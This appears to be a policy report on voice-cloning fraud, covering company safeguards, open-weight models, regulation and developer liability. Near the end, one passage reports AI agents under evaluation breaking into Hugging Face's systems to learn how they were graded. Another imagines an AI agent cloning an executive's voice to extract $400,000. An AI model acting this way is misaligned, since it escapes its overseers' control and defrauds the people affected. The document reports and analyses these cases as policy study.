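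Hassan asked ElevenLabs for figures on whether its safeguards work: how many users it had banned for fraud, how many unauthorised clones it had detected before and after the software made them, and what share of attempts to copy a no-go voice it had stopped. She also asked whether the police could trace a clip to the company and whether banned users could return.

ElevenLabs gave Axios the general statement about its safeguards. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios, and no full answer from any of the four appears to be public. Hassan leads the committee's minority, and the letters were requests, not legal orders. They may still matter as a threat, because Congress was considering several bills on deepfakes and impersonation at the time, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. No company has publicly linked a product change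 to the letters.

Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley had already written to larger AI companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta, in December 2025 to demand details of the companies' measures against scams (The Washington Times, 2025). State attorneys general do not appear to have published a comparable letter to the voice companies.

### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which clones a voice from 15 seconds of audio, in late 2022. It used the model for preset voices in its own products and began private tests with a few partners in late 2023. It planned to offer cloning to 100 outside developers on 7 March 2024 and had already set prices, according to BGR, but it postponed the launch.

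On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced a limited preview of its synthetic-voice model instead of a wide release. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) attributes this decision to the potential for misuse and describes the risks as "especially top of mind in an election year". Partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell audiences that the voice was artificial, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it.

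One of those partners, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Her doctors used audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. A spoken consent check without exceptions would have prevented this.

OpenAI said that any broad release of voice cloning should include a check that the speaker was knowingly taking part and a block list for prominent people. It also urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. It withheld cloning from the public for the time being. The speech model it launched in March 2025 offered only artificial preset voices, according to its *Introducing our next generation audio models*.

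In December 2025 OpenAI announced broader access to Custom Voices, the name it had planned to use in 2024. Customers have to apply through its sales team. According to OpenAI's *Text to speech*, they must provide a sample of the voice and a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase. Any OpenAI API customer can also create a voice from a written description, which requires no consent recording because it doesn't use a real person's voice.

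The delay lasted about 21 months, and the released product has the kind of consent check that OpenAI had recommended. The election and the Biden robocall probably contributed to the delay. The eventual release seems commercially motivated, since rivals had been selling voice clones throughout.

The threat of regulation may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. The FTC had proposed its revised supplier clause three weeks before the planned launch. OpenAI did not mention the proposal, but it did cite its "voluntary commitments", probably the safety promises that it and six other companies had made at the White House in July 2023. There was no penalty for breaking those promises, but they are the clearest sign of government influence on any of these decisions.

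### Microsoft and VibeVoice

Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024. Its researchers reported that the model matched human speech on two standard collections of recordings. They called it purely a research project, with no plans to put it in a product or give the public access, and warned that somebody could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool a voice-identification system. Microsoft cited no law as a reason for keeping the model private, and it had less to lose by doing so than a specialist voice company.

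Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open-weight model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) dates the release to 25 August 2025. The model came with an audible AI disclaimer, a hidden watermark and terms that prohibited impersonation, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*.

By 4 September Microsoft had removed the code. The next day it said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe what they had done. It first said the project would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could guarantee that for a model that strangers run on their own computers, and Microsoft later replaced the sentence with a statement that it had removed the code.

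The withdrawal was also incomplete. Volunteers had posted a backup of the code before Microsoft published its explanation, and Microsoft's page kept linking to the trained parameters of the smaller version. Copies of the larger version remain on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, including Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. One copy there carries Microsoft's restriction to research, but neither Hugging Face nor Microsoft can see what people do with the model after they download it.

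In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller real-time VibeVoice model with a more practical safeguard. Microsoft provided a set of voices already converted to numerical form instead of letting users supply their own recordings, which the company said would reduce the risk of deepfakes. Anyone who wants a different voice has to contact Microsoft.

This works better than a licence because it does not depend on the user's honesty. A skilled team might be able to rebuild what is missing, but an ordinary thief would find it easier to choose another model. Microsoft had not restored the original speech code to its page by spring 2026. It cited responsible use when it withdrew the code, and the misuse it found after release is the most likely cause. There is no sign that a regulator asked for the withdrawal.

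### Open-weight alternatives

Many other models are available. In May 2025 Resemble AI released Chatterbox, an open-weight model that clones a voice from a few seconds of audio. In a listening test that the company publicised, about 64% of listeners preferred its output to that of ElevenLabs. The company's own publicity is weak evidence that Chatterbox is better, and the test didn't measure whether listeners would mistake a cloned voice for a relative's. But the result makes it hard to argue that thieves need a commercial service to get a convincing clone.

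In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, which it says can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had considered a model that needed 15 seconds too risky for general release. The two figures do not measure quality, but they show that one developer can achieve little by withholding a model once others publish similar ones.

Running such a model takes more effort than signing up for a website, but not much more. The security company NCC Group, which Hassan quoted in her letters, found in September 2025 that people with "even limited technical and financial means" could clone voices in real time.

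Chatterbox and Qwen3-TTS have permissive licences that allow modification and commercial use. A developer can ban impersonation in a licence, as Microsoft did in its terms, and might sue a company that ignored the ban. But a ban will not deter a fraudster who already risks 20 years in prison for wire fraud, and the developer will rarely learn who the fraudster is.

Resemble AI's downloadable software, Chatterbox, adds a watermark to everything it generates. The watermark helps identify clips from honest or careless users, but it is in effect voluntary because anyone who controls the software can alter the code. Through its hosted service, the company can require a live recording and close an abuser's account, but someone who downloads Chatterbox needs no further contact with the company.

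### Whether governments stopped any model

No government measure is publicly known to have stopped the release of a voice model. The closest case is OpenAI's postponement, but the only government influence OpenAI acknowledged was a set of voluntary commitments. ElevenLabs and Microsoft acted after people abused their products.

Law has had a more definite effect on how companies offer their services. Microsoft rewrote its rules for business customers, including those who use its text-to-speech service, partly to "better align with emerging AI regulations", and named the EU AI Act as an example. Those rules govern what customers do and don't change the model itself. The European and Californian marking duties go further because they require companies to change what their generators produce, but they don't require companies to check consent.

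China has intervened most directly, through its consent rule for voice-editing services and its 2025 campaign against AI products. However, the regulator did not say whether it had forced any developer to withdraw a voice model.

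## Why most responses stopped at misuse

Most policy responses to voice-cloning fraud target the thief, the phone company or the bank. The rules that AI-generated content must be marked do not require toolmakers to prevent fraud.

Four facts plausibly explain why most responses stopped at misuse: fraud was already a crime, its victims are numerous and scattered, nobody can recall an open-weight model, and both the AI industry and the US government have resisted rules on developers. The first two explain much more of what legislators did than the other two.

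### Existing laws and scattered victims

Sexual deepfakes come from similar technology, but the law treated them very differently. Older laws often did not cover them, so legislators created new offences and new duties for platforms, and the European Union banned some of the tools. Existing fraud laws can explain, at least in part, why the EU wrote no such ban for voice fraud. Given the ban on sexual deepfake tools, a general reluctance to regulate AI companies cannot be the reason. Sexual images of schoolgirls also shocked people more than stolen money did.

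Agencies were also already policing fraud, but each could act only on those it supervised. The FCC has power over callers and phone carriers, and Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has power over payment firms. Neither can require a software company to check for consent before cloning a voice. The FTC has much wider authority over American businesses, and it was the agency that proposed making suppliers liable.

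The economist Mancur Olson supported the second explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A record company knows in advance that people will copy its singers, so it has good reason to pay lobbyists. Sharon Brightwell had no such reason until she had lost her money. Performers obtained clauses on tools in Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill, but neither clause covers people in Brightwell's position.

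Britain's refund rule shows that scattered victims can sometimes get a costly duty imposed on a powerful industry. The consumer group Which? helped them in 2016 by raising the problem through a super-complaint, a legal procedure that required the regulator to reply within 90 days. Consumer Reports had no comparable power when it sent the FTC more than 75,000 signatures about voice cloning. The British victims also benefited because banks were already used to close supervision.

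### Models that nobody can recall

Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice showed how little a developer can do once people have copied a model. This is a good reason to doubt that rules on developers would stop a determined fraudster, but governments seem to have avoided such rules for other reasons. The main objections to the FTC's supplier clause were about cost, uncertainty and legal authority. The agency also dropped the clause in December 2024, before the release of Chatterbox, VibeVoice or Qwen3-TTS, although less convincing open-weight models already existed.

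### Federal moves against state AI laws

President Trump's administration has tried since 2025 to stop states from burdening AI developers, but Congress has not agreed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to reject a pause on state AI laws, and an attempt to put similar language in a defence bill failed that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

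Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025 (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some broadband funding, and the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, noted that California had enacted significant AI laws only weeks earlier. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the effect on those laws depends on the courts and on how much states want the funding.

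The order also called for a draft federal law to override state laws, but said the draft must leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. Fraud is not among the subjects listed, though the order also allows for "other topics".

The framework the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would preserve state laws on fraud and consumer protection, according to the law firm Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that states could also still enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users. But under the framework, Congress would override state laws on AI developers' liability, a proposal the technology industry praised, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would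 Preempt State Laws* (2026).

Under this framework, Pennsylvania could still prosecute a thief who used a cloned voice, but it might be unable to pass a law making the developer pay. A victim's negligence suit against the developer is harder to classify. Negligence law applies to everybody, which suggests the suit would survive, but it also seeks to impose the kind of liability the framework opposes.

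The framework also asks Congress to "augment" the fight against AI impersonation scams. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) points out that wire fraud law already seems to cover these scams, and interprets the request as a call for more money and staff. Whether the framework is asking for new law or more resources, the request concerns people who misuse the tools.

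Members of Congress have since produced drafts of their own. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September went further both in regulating AI companies and in overriding state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on the companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Later that month technology executives signed a voluntary self-regulation framework (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026).

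No federal law overriding state AI laws appears to have passed by 5 December 2026, so state fraud and deepfake laws still apply unless a court has blocked them. California's marking requirement is probably more at risk than any fraud statute, because the December 2025 order singles out laws that require developers to disclose information.

This federal campaign came too late to explain most of the earlier decisions. The FTC abandoned its supplier clause before Trump returned to office, and New Jersey and Pennsylvania wrote their exemptions for AI companies before he signed the order. Industry opposition is a more plausible explanation for the FTC's decision, since trade groups and investors attacked the clause, but the agency never said they had persuaded it. Holding developers liable also had support. Cumming (2024), writing in October for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned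 with AI risk, quoted House members from both parties on the harms of deepfakes. One of them, the Republican Jake LaTurner, said that "developers should be held liable for the harms they cause", though he was talking about security and elections rather than calls from fake relatives.

### The argument for acting downstream

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should mostly act where a harm occurs, not on the model. Their first example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may say only that a deadline is near and a document needs attention. The harm lies in the linked page, which is never shown to the model writing the email. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones.

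Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model usually lacks the context to tell good uses from bad, so a developer who tries to build safety into it will end up refusing some honest users and helping some dishonest ones. They would put the main defences where attackers use the model's output, using tools such as email filters and lists of dangerous websites. They repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a powerful but manageable technology, like electricity or the internet. They also accepted in the essay that training a model to refuse can still slow down casual offenders.

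The argument fits much of voice fraud well. "Mum, I've had an accident" is an ordinary sentence, and a speech model receives the same text whether the recording is for a radio play or a theft. A bank that sees an unusual payment to a new account has better evidence of fraud.

The argument fits the cloning step less well, because the most important missing fact there is whether the speaker agreed. The model cannot detect this, but the company running the service can ask the speaker to read a sentence aloud. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed a similar problem in a correction to their 2024 essay. They had first treated sexual images made without consent as an exception to their rule, then accepted a reader's point that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to refuse all nude images, since this would inconvenience honest users fairly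 little. Refusing all voice cloning would harm honest users more, because people who are losing their voices need it, but much less than refusing to write any emails would. OpenAI and Microsoft each refused all voice cloning for a time and offered only preset voices.

Narayanan and Kapoor do think that companies should have some duties. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. Reviewing an account's whole history is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. They also acknowledge that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society" and that developers should morally bear some of it, although they say there is no legal way to make them. A duty to investigate credible reports of fraud, like the narrow rule that the FTC never tried, would be consistent with their position.

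The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* is more sceptical of restrictions on companies. It considers an intervention extraordinary, and so harder to justify, if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A law on cloning services would burden companies that are not directly responsible for the fraud, but it would address harm that is already happening. It would bypass normal lawmaking only if a president imposed it by decree.

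Kapoor and Narayanan prefer what they call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think American governments neglect it because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few AI companies is simpler and more satisfying. Voice fraud only partly fits this account, because the United States neglected resilience, having no general refund rule like Britain's, but did not restrict the companies either.

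Two short replies challenge how far the argument extends. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a post from May 2024, accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but objects to blanket statements that rule out safeguards within it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says that the "normal technology" argument does not cover laws on present harms such as deepfakes. That seems right for the argument's doubts about speculative dangers, but its point about missing context applies just as much to present harms, including phishing, its main example.

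### The open letter and ControlAI

The opposing view had a burst of public support in early 2024. An open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), appeared on 21 February, a month after the fake Biden robocall. Its lead author was the AI researcher Andrew Critch, according to *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats* (Brady, 2024). Other signatories included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the politician Andrew Yang and two former presidents of Estonia. Insurance Journal (2024) counted over 400 names on the morning of the letter's release, and the total later reached 1,655.

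The signatories wanted governments to fully criminalise deepfake child pornography and to punish anyone who knowingly created or spread harmful deepfakes. They also wanted the law to require AI companies to prevent their products from making such deepfakes.

ControlAI, a campaign group that works on the risks of advanced AI, had set out a more detailed plan three weeks earlier. Its *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) called for developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their systems from producing fraudulent content, and that users could not easily get around those steps. The group's policy paper, *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), proposed making developers liable for negligence if they failed. Companies that provide models or rent out computing power would face the same liability and would have to verify customers and watch for misuse, much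 as banks must look for money laundering.

Miotti and Wasil argue that it is easier to act on the few groups that can train a powerful generator than on the billions of people who can make a deepfake. They give the example of satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them to guide weapons. They also recognise that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it, so their plan depends on keeping models behind services that can cut off a user.

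This reasoning is now weak for voice cloning because a thief can run a capable open-weight model at home without renting computing power. To restrict cloning to hosted services, governments would have to stop developers from releasing more such models.

Miotti and Wasil also analyzed the Biden robocall. They expected existing law to penalize only its creator, not anyone who had supplied the services. Contrary to their prediction, the carrier Lingo also had to pay, but ElevenLabs, whose software made the voice, faced no consequences. Under their plan, a court would have asked whether ElevenLabs had been negligent. That is a fair question, because the service let a paying customer clone a sitting president's voice.

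Governments adopted much of the first two demands, mainly for sexual images. The third has had little success, and the EU's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes comes closest to meeting it. No major jurisdiction appears to have made companies that rent out computing power liable for their customers' deepfakes.

### Fraud as a warning shot

The campaigners saw deepfakes partly as a warning shot, a limited harm that alerts people to a larger danger in time to act on it. The open letter begins with experts' warnings that AI could do significant harm to humanity. Miotti and Wasil, who had both written about extinction risks from AI the year before, called deepfakes "one of the first clear instances" of advancing AI threatening society. They wanted rules on deepfakes to create guardrails that would also protect people from later threats.

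The argument has practical appeal because governments that learn to supervise developers while the typical loss is a few thousand dollars will have staff, legal powers and experience when something worse happens. Governments that wait for the worse event may have to write their first rules in a panic or too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. The term refers to an advanced AI acting against the intentions of its developer or user, with disastrous results. They warn that measures against it, such as keeping powerful models in a few hands, could make ordinary misuse harder to withstand. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, regards technology executives' talk of apocalypse as a way to divert attention. His objection is a useful caution here because the theft of $15,000 from Brightwell deserves a response whether or not it is a sign of what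 is to come.

Research on disasters helps explain why these frauds did not work as a warning. In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, is concentrated in a place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such an event can push a problem up the political agenda, especially if organised groups are ready to use it. Congress passed an oil pollution law within a year and a half of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, after failing for more than a decade to agree on one.

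Calls from fake relatives have almost none of these features. They happen to one family at a time, all over the country, and many never become public. The theft from Arup was sudden and very large, but the public did not learn the company's name for months, and the main lesson for other businesses was to check payments.

The Biden robocall fits Birkland's description far better. Thousands of voters in one state received it over a weekend, and it was national news within days. The FCC responded quickly with a ruling on callers that it was already considering. A focusing event tends to speed up whatever policy is ready, and in January 2024 no rule on developers was ready for a vote.

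Events in the summer of 2026, none of them frauds, moved American politics towards rules on developers. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how they were being graded. The Senate draft with a power to block models followed within weeks. According to *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026), winning candidates in the November midterm elections had campaigned on limiting data centres and, in one case, on a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models.

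### Laws that do bind frontier developers

California, New York and the European Union have placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier developers. These laws have a different purpose from the fraud measures, though they do touch on fraud.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU duties on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
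| Main models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | A similar threshold | Strictest duties normally start above 10²⁵ operations |
| Harm at issue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (text passed in June 2025) | "Systemic" risks to health, safety, rights or society |
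| Where fraud comes in | Only if a model steals or extorts without meaningful human oversight | Only if a model commits a crime without meaningful human intervention (same text) | Not one of the four main risks in the code of practice |

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

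The background to SB 53 includes an expert report, commissioned by Newsom and published in June 2025, that mentions the use of cloned voices in financial scams as one way criminals misuse AI. The legislature's own findings concentrate on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation. That might include an enormous deception campaign, but a scam call to one person is far below the scale the code is meant to address. The EU named fraud among its reasons for the separate duty to mark synthetic media.

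SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in losses from a single incident is far above any known voice-cloning fraud. All the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI for 2025 totaled $893 million, across more than 22,000 complaints. It would take about 39 thefts as large as Arup's, or nearly 67,000 the size of Brightwell's, to reach $1 billion.

A larger loss would not be enough either. The Californian definition covers three kinds of event: a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits certain acts without meaningful human oversight. Those acts include cyberattacks, extortion and theft, and the law specifically includes theft by false pretence, a form of fraud. If a gang used cloned voices to steal $2 billion in one operation, the theft would not fall under the third kind, because people were directing it, but it would if an unsupervised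 frontier model had committed it.

Most voice-cloning models are also too small for these laws. The larger version of VibeVoice is built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters, which Alibaba trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 8 × 10²³ operations for this model. That is less than 1% of California's threshold, and the extra training on speech is unlikely to close the gap. SB 53 covers companies such as OpenAI because of their largest models, but it does not require them to check whether a customer has permission to clone a particular voice.

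### When no person directs the model

A person directed every known cloned-voice fraud, even if software generated much of the speech. The frauds are therefore very weak evidence about whether a model would deceive people without anyone telling it to. But they show that a synthetic voice can persuade an employee to move millions of dollars, and an uncontrolled model could use the same capability.

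Rules that apply when a company offers a product may also come too late for such a model. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the summer's incidents happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. They want legal standards for how companies conduct that work. Consent checks, watermarks, refunds and the FTC's supplier clause would have had no bearing on the incidents, since there was no customer.

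Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect overdue invoices as quickly as possible. The agent, which was not told to lie, clones the voice of a customer's finance chief from a conference video, calls the customer's accounts department and obtains $400,000 that the customer does not owe. A wire fraud charge requires a person who intended to defraud, and the manager who set the task may not have. SB 53's definition of catastrophe would not cover the theft because the loss is far below $1 billion. The customer could demand its money back and might sue the company for negligence.

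The callbacks and payment holds that might have stopped the Arup fraud could also have prevented this theft, because they work the same way whether the caller is a thief or an unsupervised AI agent. But these checks protect only payments, and an AI agent that can imitate an executive could just as easily ask an employee for a password.
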